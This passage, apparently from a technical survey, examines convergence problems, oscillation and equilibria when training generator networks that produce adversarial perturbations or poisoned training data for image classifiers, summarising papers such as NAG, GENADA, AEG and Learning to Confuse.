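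Cross-entropy flattens at the opposite end, on images where the attack has hardly begun to work. Its slope with respect to the true class's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. With two classes and a logit lead of 20, 1 − p is about 0.000000002, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. GAP's outer logarithm compensates for small slopes, but this rounding makes the cross-entropy zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the code needs a safeguard for such images.

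Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studied these rounding errors in attacks that search separately for each image. To correct them, they divided the logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant, and multiplied the result by a factor that keeps the gradient as large as possible. On one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, a 100-step attack with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.1%. The same attack lowered it to 40.1% with rescaled logits, and also with a plain difference between two logits as the loss. On the other defended classifiers, rescaling lowered accuracy by less than four points, so severe stalling of this kind was rare.

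Undefended classifiers can also produce zero gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in classifiers of ballot marks and also switched to a loss based on logit differences. Poursaeed and colleagues got their best results on Inception with a logit-based loss too, but they don't attribute this to rounding.

Small gradients can be a bigger problem for generators than for per-image attacks. An attack that keeps only the sign of the gradient can use even a very small gradient, as long as rounding hasn't reduced it to zero. But a generator's update averages gradients over a batch, so an image with a slope of 0.000001 has practically no influence next to one with a slope of 0.5. The relativistic loss reduces this imbalance at the start of training.

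### Limits that block the gradient

NAG and GENADA keep each perturbation value within the budget by computing ε·tanh(a), where a is the generator's raw output. The slope of tanh is 0.42 at a = 1, 0.0099 at a = 3 and 0.00018 at a = 5, so a pixel with a raw output of 5 receives about 1/5,500 of the gradient it would get at zero. If its perturbation should be −ε instead, training may take a very long time to change it.

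GAP's scaling behaves differently because it multiplies the whole array by one factor. Once the array exceeds the budget, the raw values can keep growing in proportion without changing the perturbation. But a single extreme value can shrink all the others. With a budget of 10, raw values of 25 and 10 become 10 and 4. If the first raw value grows to 100, the scaled values become 10 and 1.

Clipping the perturbed image to the valid pixel range can also block gradients. If a pixel has the value 250 and the generator adds 10, clipping reduces the sum from 260 to 255. A slightly smaller or larger addition would give the same 255, so the gradient is zero, even if subtracting 10 would fool the classifier. Methods that optimise the pixels directly can avoid this by clipping after each step, because they compute the next gradient at the clipped value and can still move the pixel away from the limit.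 A generator often recovers too, because gradients from pixels that haven't reached the limit still update the same weights.

### Batch noise and the learning rate

NAG uses batches of 32 images for the deeper classifiers. If the true fooling rate is 80%, the rate measured on one such batch has a standard error of seven percentage points, so a curve of per-batch rates will fluctuate even if the generator's weights don't change. Scoring every checkpoint on the same images removes this variation, but the curve can still fluctuate because each update follows the gradient of a different batch.

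When a single weight is near a minimum, gradient noise with variance σ² keeps the average loss about ησ²/4 above the minimum, where η is the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts this excess to about a tenth. The loss then drops quickly and levels off, which can look like new learning, although much of the improvement comes from the weight fluctuating less around the minimum.

A learning rate that falls too fast can stop training before the generator has converged. If the rate halves every epoch and the gradients stay the same size, all later epochs together can move the weights no further than the current epoch can. *PAR-AdvGAN* trains for 60 epochs and cuts the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 at epoch 50, so the last ten epochs allow about as much movement as one earlier epoch. To test whether the learning rate caused a plateau, one can return to a checkpoint from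 the plateau, raise the rate for several epochs and lower it again. If attack success on held-out images ends up higher, the first run had stalled.

### When the attack differs from training

GENADA computes the perturbation for a time series x as ε·tanh(G(x)) during training and ε·sign(G(x)) during the attack, where G(x) is the generator's raw output. The sign function perturbs every value by the full budget ε, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient would reach the generator if it were used in training.

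The two versions agree only when tanh is close to saturation. A raw output of 3 gives 0.995ε in training and ε in the attack, but a raw output of 0.1 gives about 0.1ε in training and ε in the attack. If a value drifts from 0.01 to −0.01, the training loss barely changes, but the attack's perturbation jumps from +ε to −ε. The measured success rate can therefore fluctuate after the training loss has settled. Scoring each checkpoint with both functions would show whether the switch causes these fluctuations.

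A second version of GENADA learns by distillation. The generator is trained to reproduce stored perturbations from an iterative attack, with the mean squared difference as its main loss, so it converges towards that attack. These perturbations contain many values between −ε and +ε, which a sign function can't produce, so this version uses tanh in both training and attack. *GENADA* states that a perfectly distilled generator can't exceed the iterative attack's fooling rate, but an imperfectly distilled one did on two targets. The fooling rate therefore has to be measured directly rather than inferred from the distillation loss.

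### Repeated passes through the generator

A generator normally perturbs an image in one pass, but an attacker might feed the result back in and add another perturbation to strengthen the attack. *PAR-AdvGAN* reports that the perturbation grows rapidly when AdvGAN's generator runs repeatedly. AdvGAN treats each perturbed image as a new original, so it has no information about how much the image has already changed. The weights are fixed across these passes, so the growth is not a sign that training has diverged.

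The remedy has three parts. The generator receives the original image x₀ alongside the current perturbed image, so it can account for earlier changes. Training runs ten passes per batch, so the generator learns from partly perturbed images as well as clean ones. The loss penalises the L2 norm of each new perturbation and the total L2 distance from x₀.

The next table shows the perturbation size and success rate of *PAR-AdvGAN* with one, two or three passes at attack time. The surrogate was Inception-v3, and the success rate is averaged over seven other classifiers.

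| Passes at attack time | Perturbation size | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.29 | 55.6% |
| 2 | 9.27 | 66.5% |
| 3 | 9.95 | 72.8% |

The perturbation still grows, but by less each time. The second pass added 0.98 and the third 0.68, and the increments also shrank with two other surrogates, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Part of the higher success must come from the larger perturbations. At similar sizes, the new method still succeeds more often than AdvGAN (72.8% at size 9.95, compared with 63.8% at 10.26). This comparison tests all three parts of the remedy together, so it doesn't show which helped.

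GENADA's iterative version prevents this growth by limiting each of its T passes to changing a value by at most ε/T, so the total change never exceeds ε. During training, the number of passes starts at three and rises by one each epoch until it reaches T. With T = 15, the training problem keeps changing for the first 12 epochs, so losses from that period are not directly comparable.

### Diversity also has to settle

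A generator that turns random inputs into universal perturbations can keep a high fooling rate while its outputs become nearly identical. If training uses only a fooling loss and one perturbation has a lower loss than all others, the average loss is lowest when the generator outputs that perturbation for every random input. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) calls such a generator degenerate and adds a diversity loss to prevent this.

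NAG's diversity loss rewards a large cosine distance between the classifier's outputs for the same image under two perturbations.

For example, suppose perturbation A has a fooling loss of 0.20 and B has 0.26, and the cosine distance between the classifier's outputs for them is 0.3. A generator that always outputs A has a total loss of 0.20. If it outputs each half the time, the average fooling loss is 0.23, and two random outputs differ half the time, so the average distance is 0.15. With a weight λ on diversity, the total is 0.23 − 0.15λ, which is lower than for A alone if λ is above 0.2. If λ is between 0.1 and 0.2, a mixture with a small enough share of B still has a lower total than A alone. At 0.1 or below, the total is lowest when the generator collapses to A. NAG's results on ResNet-50 show the same trade-off, with a smaller weight giving more fooling and less variety.

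Mopuri and colleagues found that 257 labels covered 95% of VGG-F's predictions under NAG's perturbations, compared with 173 under the older universal ones. But a single perturbation can send different images to different labels, so the count doesn't directly measure how much the perturbations differ from one another.

Hayes and Danezis trained the UAN against VGG-19 on ImageNet and, at successive training steps, compared the perturbations it produced from two different random vectors. The structural similarity of the perturbations, which is 1 for identical images, was low at first and never rose above 0.8. The mean squared difference between them increased throughout training. The UAN therefore didn't collapse, even though its loss has no diversity term.

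The rising mean squared difference is weaker evidence than the cosine similarity because it also grows with the size of the perturbations. If two patterns keep their shapes but become ten times stronger, their mean squared difference rises a hundredfold, while their cosine similarity stays the same.

On CIFAR-10, error rates under the UAN's attack differed by no more than one percentage point between a fixed input vector and random vectors on any of three classifiers, so varying the perturbations had little effect on success. It may therefore be possible to avoid a collapse during training without losing much success, but a collapse could not be detected from the success curve alone.

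### Checks during and after training

*AdvSynGNN* (2026), which trains a generator to alter the edges of graphs, tracks a five-epoch moving average of the losses, the gradient norm in each network, and the entropy of the generator's edge changes, which falls if the generator keeps making the same few changes. Its generator trains against a discriminator, but the same three kinds of measurement are useful with a frozen classifier. Plotting the raw losses also helps, because a five-epoch average hides a swing that repeats every five epochs.

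The gradient norm needs to be read together with the loss, because it can be small both when training has settled and when it has stalled. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) tracked classifiers during training and found that the gradient norm first rose, then fell as training settled. When sharpness-aware minimisation used very large weight perturbations, training entered a flat region with small gradients and stagnated before reaching a low loss. A generator with a small gradient and a poor loss may have stalled in a similar way.

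Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose a test for whether a per-image attack has converged. They record the lowest loss so far at every step, then divide its drop over the last ten steps by its drop over the whole run. A result of 1% or more means that the attack hasn't converged. For a generator, one could apply the test to validation losses at evenly spaced checkpoints. If the best loss fell from 4.00 to 1.00 overall and from 1.10 to 1.00 over the last ten checkpoints, the result is 3.3%, so training should continue. The 1% threshold would need retuning for generators, and a run whose learning rate has decayed too far would pass the test without having converged.

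A fixed probe set of a few dozen images, plus fixed random vectors if the generator uses them, shows whether the outputs have settled. At each checkpoint, one computes the size of the change in each perturbation since the last checkpoint, divided by the perturbation's current norm. If the success curve is flat but the changes are large, the generator is moving between about equally successful perturbations. If the changes are close to zero, the generator has either converged or stalled.

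The same probe set can show whether an image-dependent generator has collapsed. If swapping perturbations between images barely lowers the attack's success rate, the generator is effectively producing a universal perturbation.

Training from several random seeds shows whether a result is repeatable, but not whether it is the best possible. NAG's ten training runs against VGG-F all reached between 93.3% and 93.7%, but when Mopuri and colleagues computed the diversity loss on a convolutional layer instead of the output probabilities, all ten runs reached between 94.7% and 95.0%.

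A strong per-image attack at the same budget gives a more demanding comparison, since the best perturbation for each input produces a loss at least as high as the generator's. In *GENADA*, the ten-step iterative attack had a higher fooling rate than the best single-pass generator in six of nine dataset-target combinations, by 1 to 43 percentage points. Such a gap may be due to incomplete training, a generator that can't represent the best perturbations, or poor generalisation to test inputs. Comparing the two attacks on training inputs as well would isolate the effect of poor generalisation.

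The comparison attack can also stall. On electricity-use data with a recurrent network as the target, the iterative attack in *GENADA* fooled the classifier on 11.3% of inputs, compared with 36.1% for a single gradient step and 67.4% for the best iterative generator. The iterative attack clearly missed perturbations that existed within the budget. Pintor and colleagues found another cause of weak comparisons in four widely used software libraries, whose iterative attacks returned the last point reached even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

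Pintor and colleagues also recommend running an attack without a perturbation budget when nothing else explains its failure. If it still fails, the problem lies in the loss or its gradients. The same test works for a universal perturbation because, without a budget, it could replace every image with one fixed picture and change nearly all ImageNet labels. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when an attack passes every check.

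### A stationarity measure for one perturbed input

The gradient norm at the pixels is a poor test of convergence under a budget, because the best perturbation often lies at the edge, where the loss is still rising outwards. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, use a measure that takes the budget into account. Let x₀ be the original image, x the perturbed image and g the gradient of the classifier's loss at x. The measure c is the largest increase in loss that the gradient predicts for a move from x to any other image x′ within the budget:

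c(x) = max over x′ of ⟨x′ − x, g⟩, with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies matching pixel values and adds the results. Since x′ − x = (x′ − x₀) − (x − x₀), only the first part depends on x′. Its product with g is largest when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its own gradient, which gives ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Therefore

c(x) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, g⟩

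Suppose ε = 10, the gradient at two pixels is (0.3, −0.1), and the current perturbation is (10, 4). Then

ε‖g‖₁ = 10 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 4

⟨x − x₀, g⟩ = 10 × 0.3 + 4 × (−0.1) = 2.6

c = 4 − 2.6 = 1.4

The first pixel contributes nothing to c because it is already at the correct edge. The second should move from +4 to −10, which would raise the loss by about 14 × 0.1 = 1.4. If the gradient is still (0.3, −0.1) after that move, c falls to zero. The measure c is also zero if the gradient vanishes inside the budget.

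Wang, Ma and colleagues tested the measure with a ten-step attack on CIFAR-10. They grouped the perturbed images by c, from 0 to 0.1, and found that groups with lower c had lower accuracy and higher loss. For 20 images, c fell consistently towards zero as the attack proceeded, while the loss levelled off at very different values. This makes c easier to compare between images than the loss.

A low value of c can still come from the flat losses described earlier. If the gradient shrinks to a millionth of its size, so does c, even if the perturbation is no better. Dividing c by ε‖g‖₁ removes this effect as long as the gradient isn't exactly zero. The result lies between 0 and 2, and is 0.35 in the example. The formula also doesn't account for the valid pixel range. A pixel of 250 can rise by only 5, so with a positive gradient it would still add to c at 255, even though it can go no further.

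The measure applies to single perturbed inputs, not to the generator's weights. Suppose a universal perturbation has one pixel with a current value of 0, and the gradient there is +1 for one image and −1 for another. With ε = 10, c is 10 for each image, because changing the pixel separately for each image would raise that image's loss. But the average gradient is zero, so no small change to the shared perturbation would raise the average loss. The same can happen with an image-dependent generator if it can't produce different perturbations for the two images. High values of c across many images therefore show that per-image attacks could still improve, while the gradient with respect to the weights shows whether the generator can.

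## Oscillation when the classifier is trained at the same time

Suppose every image has two features, A and B, and either one is enough to identify its class. The classifier relies on one feature, the generator's budget lets it corrupt one, and the attack succeeds when the two are the same. If the classifier relies on A, the generator's best response is to corrupt A, and the attack succeeds every time. The classifier's best response is then to rely on B, which cuts attack success to zero. The generator switches to B, the classifier returns to A, and the cycle repeats because one of the two networks can always gain by switching.

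They can escape the cycle by choosing at random. If the classifier relies on A with probability p and the generator corrupts A with probability q, the attack success rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, this becomes (1 + xy)/2. Apart from the constants, the game is therefore

F(x, y) = xy

where the classifier controls x and tries to lower F, and the generator controls y and tries to raise it. At x = y = 0 both networks choose evenly, the attack succeeds half the time, and neither network can change that rate on its own. This point is the equilibrium.

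### Gradient steps in the xy game

The slope of F is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y. Whether gradient training reaches the equilibrium depends on how the two updates are combined. The step size η is 0.1 here, and x′ and y′ are the values of x and y after one step.

With simultaneous updates, each network responds to the other's old value:

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx

x′² + y′² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

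At a step size of η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, so the two networks spiral outwards. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. The distance grows by about 37% per full turn at η = 0.1 and by about 3% at η = 0.01.

With alternating updates, the classifier moves first and the generator responds to its new value:

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx′

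These updates never change the quantity x² − ηxy + y². To see this, use y′ − ηx′ = y and x′ + ηy = x:

x′² − ηx′y′ + y′² = x′² + y′y = x′(x′ + ηy) + y² = x′x + y² = x² − ηxy + y²

The point (x, y) therefore stays on one ellipse, which is almost a circle. The update has determinant 1 and trace 2 − η², so it acts like a rotation by an angle θ with cos θ = 1 − η²/2 = 0.995. That gives θ = 0.100 radians, so the point completes a turn every 2π/θ ≈ 63 steps.

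An extragradient update takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point:

x̃ = x − ηy, ỹ = y + ηx

x′ = x − ηỹ = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx̃ = (1 − η²)y + ηx

x′² + y′² = ((1 − η²)² + η²)(x² + y²) = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²)

The distance now shrinks by a factor of √0.9901, or about 0.995, per step. The price is that each step needs two rounds of gradients. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, the rules lead to very different places:

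| Update rule | Distance from equilibrium after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.73 |
| Alternating | about 0.10 |
| Extragradient | 0.014 |

The attack success rate depends on the product xy, which completes two oscillations per rotation. With alternating updates, the success rate therefore peaks about every 31 steps and averages close to 50%, its equilibrium value. A smoothed success curve could look converged while both networks are still cycling.

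Real training losses also contain terms that depend only on the classifier, such as its loss on clean images, and these can damp the oscillation. If F includes an extra term (a/2)x², a simultaneous update multiplies areas in the (x, y) plane by 1 − ηa + η², so the spiral turns inwards when a exceeds η.

### Features whose weights change sign

The same reversal occurs in a model closer to real classifiers. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analyse a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight. They call a feature non-robust if the perturbation budget is at least as large as the feature's average value μ for the positive class, because the attacker can then push that average to zero or below.

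Suppose a feature has an average of μ = 0.01 and the attacker has a budget of 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the average down to −0.01. A classifier fitted to the perturbed data then gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker now does best to shift the average up to 0.03, and the next classifier makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-zero weight on such a feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. If there are enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the weights never converge.

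Yet this game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The attacker shifts every non-robust feature by exactly μ, which makes the feature's average zero, and the classifier gives the feature no weight. Repeated best responses do not reach this equilibrium because the attacker always uses the full budget instead of stopping at μ.

To test the theory, Balcan and colleagues built a dataset with one robust feature that matches the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak non-robust ones. They first trained a classifier by having it and the attacker repeatedly reply to each other, and it reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. They then trained another by putting the formula for the worst perturbation directly into the classifier's loss, which turns the game into a single minimisation. This classifier reached 70% accuracy both on clean data and under attack.

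They trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones and varied how many gradient steps it took in each round. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. With one extra step, the robust accuracy of repeated replies dropped by 10%, and with two extra steps by almost 20%. Replying more fully to the current attack made the classifier worse against the next one. The attacks came from a formula or a per-image search, so the experiments do not show how large the effect would be with a trained generator.

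### Repeated attack and retraining

Hayes and Danezis ran 20 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19. In each round they fully trained a new UAN generator against the current classifier, then fully retrained the classifier on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. The retrained classifier correctly labelled nearly all of the images perturbed by the previous generator, but a new generator trained against it fooled it again.

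Attack success fell by 25% between the first and last rounds and then levelled off. Hayes and Danezis do not say whether the fall is relative or in percentage points. If the first attack had the 66.6% error rate that their UAN reached on VGG-19 in the main experiments, the final rate would be about 50% if the fall is relative, or 42% if it is in percentage points.

They call the result an equilibrium, but each network can still improve a great deal by adapting to the other, so it is not an equilibrium in the sense used above. Within every round, the attack's success rate swings from about half of the images to almost none. A plot showing only the results after each new attack would be a flat line and hide this swing.

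A falling success rate could mean that the classifier is gradually learning to resist all the generators, or that it learns each new defence while forgetting older ones. Distinguishing the two requires testing later classifiers against earlier attacks. *Machine vs Machine* runs this test with a simpler attack, a single gradient step on each image, over 80 rounds on MNIST. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 38 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives error rates in percent from the paper's 2017 version.

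| Classifier | Attack from round 1 | Attack from round 2 | New attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 100.0 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| Retrained once | 0.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Retrained twice | 99.9 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Retrained 80 times | 33.5 | 27.3 | 44.2 |

The second retraining made the classifier resistant to the second attack but almost completely restored its vulnerability to the first, much as the classifier in the opening example returns to feature A. By round 80 the classifier was moderately resistant to both old and new attacks, but its error rate still swung between roughly 0% and 50% within each round. A newly trained attack network then raised this classifier's error rate to 91.1%, so most of the resistance was specific to the single-step attack.

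### Minimax, maximin and alternating training

Training each network to completion in every round is slow, and *Machine vs Machine* also proposes ways to train a classifier and an attack network together. Let J(θ, φ) be the classifier's loss on perturbed images, with θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the generator's. The three approaches differ in which network has to anticipate the other:

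- Minimax training looks for the classifier with the lowest loss after the generator has made its best reply.
- Maximin training looks for the generator that causes the highest loss after the classifier has made its best reply.
- Alternating training takes ordinary gradient steps for both networks, and neither anticipates the other.

The maximin loss is never higher than the minimax loss, because the network that moves last has the advantage. In the two-feature game with fixed choices, attack success is 0% if the classifier moves last and 100% if the generator does. If both networks can randomise, it is 50% in either order.

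The minimax algorithm repeats two updates:

φ ← φ + σ∇_φ J

θ ← θ − λ∇_θ [ J + (γ/2)‖∇_φ J‖² ]

Here σ and λ are step sizes. The added term is large when the generator could still raise the loss quickly, so the classifier moves towards weights at which the generator can raise the loss little further. Maximin training uses the same algorithm with the roles of the classifier and generator swapped.

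In the xy game, the slope with respect to y is x, so the penalty is (γ/2)x², the damping term from the earlier calculation. With γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √0.91 (about 0.954) on average. The penalty therefore turns an outward spiral into a fairly fast inward one, at least in this simple case.

In the 2018 revision of their paper, Hamm and Mehra test the finished classifiers on MNIST. The table gives error rates in percent for a single gradient step and for a new attack network trained against the finished classifier.

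| Budget (pixels from −1 to 1) | Minimax, new network | Alternating, new network | Minimax, gradient step | Alternating, gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 10.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| 0.4 | 36.4 | 89.7 | 7.9 | 33.4 |

Minimax and alternating training performed almost equally at small budgets, but minimax training was much better at the largest budget. This advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, where new attack networks produced error rates of 23.9% to 26.6% after minimax training and 23.8% to 25.8% after alternating training, compared with 22.2% for an undefended classifier on clean images. Both classifiers had learned to resist this kind of generator but little else, since a single gradient step still caused errors on 72% to 78% of images, compared with 77% to 82% for the undefended classifier.

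The maximin classifier appears only in plots of test error during training. Minimax runs ended with the highest error, alternating runs were in the middle, and maximin runs had the lowest, as the theory predicts for exact solutions. A low error during joint training can also come from a weak generator, so these plots don't show that maximin training gives the best defence. Of the two classifiers tested on MNIST, the minimax classifier had the higher error during training but was more robust at the largest budgets.

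### Joint training to build a stronger attack

A classifier trained alongside a generator can also serve the attacker. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, consider an attacker who cannot query the target and knows only what class of classifiers it belongs to. In their method, known as AEG, the surrogate is not frozen but keeps learning to resist, which pushes the generator towards attacks that are hard for any classifier in the class. The objective is

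max over G, min over f of E[ℓ(f(G(x, y, z)), y)] + λE[ℓ(f(x), y)]

G takes the original image x, its label y and a random input z, and outputs the perturbed image. The second term keeps the surrogate f accurate on clean images, as a real target would be. Without this term, G might learn to attack classifiers that are too inaccurate for practical use.

One round of training works as follows.

1. An encoder turns the image into a set of features and a list of probabilities, one for each of K categories, where K is the number of classes. The generator draws one category at random, which may act as a target class for the attack.
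2. A decoder receives the features, the category and the true label. It outputs a perturbation, and a scaled tanh keeps it within the budget.
3. The generator updates its weights on the same batch until it fools the surrogate or has taken 20 steps.
4. The surrogate updates its weights to classify perturbed and clean images correctly.

The optimiser is ExtraAdam, which combines the extragradient method with Adam's step sizes. Bose and colleagues got the strongest attacks when they also trained the surrogate on images perturbed by other methods, such as PGD. Their schedule of up to 20 generator steps for each surrogate step doesn't quite match the objective. It brings the generator close to its best reply to the surrogate, as in minimax training, whereas the objective requires the surrogate's best reply to the generator.

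The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the four target architectures that differ from the surrogate's. The baseline is the strongest per-image attack tested, which applies random transformations to the image during the search.

| Surrogate | AEG | Best per-image attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9 | 81.1 |
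| DenseNet-121 | 91.4 | 65.9 |
| VGG-16 | 91.2 | 62.1 |

With a Wide ResNet as the surrogate, the paper lists two average results for AEG, 72% and 91%, compared with 85% for the same per-image attack. The gap between the two AEG results suggests that the outcome can depend heavily on the details of training. AEG also had little or no advantage when the attacker knew more. When the surrogate shared the target's architecture and training data, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.5% for AEG and 99.9% for two of the per-image attacks.

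Adversarially trained classifiers were harder to fool. AEG raised error rates from 13–22% on clean images to 41–52% against four CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on perturbed images from several other networks. Against a classifier trained on strong iterative attacks, it raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

These results are good evidence for the complete method, but they do not isolate the effect of training the generator and classifier at the same time. The comparison attacks search separately for each image and use an ordinary pre-trained surrogate, while AEG has a trained generator, a random input and a more robust surrogate. Training the same generator against the final surrogate, with its weights frozen, would show how much the simultaneous training adds. High attack success also doesn't show that the two networks reached an equilibrium.

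### When an equilibrium exists

Bose and colleagues prove that swapping the maximum and minimum in their objective does not change its value, which implies that the game has an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the generator can produce any random perturbation within the budget. It also assumes a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, and a convex class of classifiers, meaning that averaging the outputs of two classifiers in the class gives another classifier in it.

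Under these conditions only the generator has to randomise. If ℓ is convex, then for any image

ℓ(½f₁ + ½f₂) ≤ ½ℓ(f₁) + ½ℓ(f₂)

so averaging two classifiers is at least as good as tossing a coin to choose between them. Linear classifiers on fixed features meet the convexity condition, as does the class of all possible classifiers. Neural networks with one fixed architecture generally do not, and Bose and colleagues say that they have not proved the result for them.

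Earlier in 2020, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues showed in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that there may be no equilibrium. In their game, neither player randomises, the loss counts errors, and the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing an image. The attacker therefore moves only images close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. Once it has moved all the positive examples out of a strip beside the boundary, the classifier gains by relabelling the strip if any negative examples remain there. The attacker's moves are then no longer its best response, and the cycle continues.

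Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on whether the attacker is penalised for changing images. Pinot and colleagues note that, without a penalty, the attacker can push every image towards the boundary, including images it cannot move across. In a symmetrical example this leaves the best boundary where it was, so a trivial equilibrium exists. The equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues found also depends on there being no penalty, because the attacker keeps shifting features to which the classifier gives no weight. If those shifts carried any penalty, the attacker would stop making them, and the features would become useful to the classifier again.

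Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both players randomise. They prove that the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies, can then be made arbitrarily small. This holds for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, including one that only counts errors.

Their example places all negative examples at 0 on a line and the positive examples at −1 and 1, half at each. The attacker can move any example by up to 1. One classifier labels only points to the left of −½ as positive, and the other only points to the right of ½. Either classifier alone has a 100% error rate under attack. Choosing between them by coin toss reduces this to 75%, because only one of them misclassifies a negative example moved to −1 or 1. If the attacker always moves negative examples to 1, always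 using the first classifier cuts the error rate to 50%. If the attacker also chooses between −1 and 1 by coin toss, neither side can improve on 75%.

The example works only because the classifier is limited to two options. The average of the two scoring functions is negative everywhere, and a classifier that labels everything negative has an error rate of 50% under any attack. The convexity condition of Bose and colleagues adds such averages to the options, and Meunier and colleagues confirm that a randomised classifier is unnecessary when the loss and the class of classifiers are both convex. They add that no convex loss is a fully reliable substitute for counting errors under attack, so the result supports only limited conclusions about attack success.

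The results are therefore compatible:

| Does the classifier randomise? | Does the attacker randomise? | Conditions | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Loss counts errors, changes cost something | None |
| No | No | Linear classifier, independent features, free changes | Exists |
| No | Yes | Convex loss, convex class | Exists |
| Yes | Yes | Bounded loss | Exists at least approximately |

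Ordinary joint training produces a single classifier, so it cannot reach an equilibrium that requires several. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 against per-image attacks. The mixtures improved robust accuracy by a little over 1% compared with one adversarially trained classifier, and even a mixture of two took about four times as long to train.

Old checkpoints could provide a mixture with less computation. With alternating updates in the xy game, y changes at each step by η times the new x, so the average of x over T steps is (y_T − y₀)/(ηT). Because y stays bounded, this average approaches zero as T grows. Choosing a checkpoint at random for each image would then come close to the equilibrium, although no single checkpoint does. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and averaging the checkpoints' weights is not the same as choosing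 among their predictions.

### A generator that alters the training data

In the games above, the generator perturbs the images that the classifier has to label. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, train a generator to perturb the classifier's training images instead, so that the classifier later fails on clean ones. With θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the generator's, the problem is

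max over φ of Σ ℓ(f_θ*(x), y), where θ* minimises Σ ℓ(f_θ(x + G_φ(x)), y)

The generator affects the first sum only through θ*, the classifier's weights after training. If those weights are fixed, the classifier's loss on clean images does not depend on the generator. Training the generator therefore requires a gradient that passes through the classifier's training.

Feng and colleagues report that when they updated the two networks in direct alternation, neither converged in practice. Their solution separates the updates. Each trial has these steps:

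1. The code gives the classifier new random weights.
2. It trains the classifier on perturbed images while the generator stays frozen. At every step i it records the classifier's weights θᵢ and the batch of images, which together form the classifier's trajectory.
3. It goes back through the trajectory. At each recorded step, it uses the current generator to compute the weights that the classifier would have had after one more update, θ′ = θᵢ − α∇ℓ(f_θᵢ(xᵢ + G_φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ), where α is the classifier's learning rate. This is the pseudo-update, since the classifier itself does not change.
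4. It measures the loss of the classifier with weights θ′ on clean images and updates the generator to raise that loss.

They run 500 such trials. For a small α, the clean loss after a pseudo-update is approximately

L_clean(θᵢ) − α⟨∇L_clean(θᵢ), ∇L_perturbed(θᵢ)⟩

The generator increases the oscillation by making the classifier's gradients on perturbed and clean images point in opposite directions, so a training step that improves the classifier on perturbed images makes it worse on clean ones.

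The procedure probably helps because each network trains against a fixed opponent. New random weights in every trial also stop the generator from fitting one particular classifier. Storing a whole trajectory takes a lot of memory, so Feng and colleagues also describe a version that updates a copy of the generator during step 2. The original generator keeps supplying the perturbations, and the copy replaces it only at the end of the trial.

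On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on clean images reached 77.28% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points over ten repetitions. Training on images perturbed by up to 0.032 reduced accuracy to 28.77%, with a standard deviation of 2.80 points. This standard deviation is about 16 times as large, but small compared with the 48.5-point drop in accuracy. On a two-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to guessing, with a standard deviation of 11.19 points.

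The MNIST result was more extreme, with accuracy falling from 99.32% to 0.25%. This is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the classifier had learned a consistently wrong rule. The trained classifiers still predicted the correct label 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, when Feng and colleagues gave them only the perturbations. This suggests that the classifiers had learned to predict the label from the perturbation, which was missing from the clean test images.

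These figures show that the procedure reliably produces harmful training data. But the standard deviations measure variation between repetitions, not between successive trials, so they do not show that the generator had stopped changing by trial 500.

### Joint training in 2026

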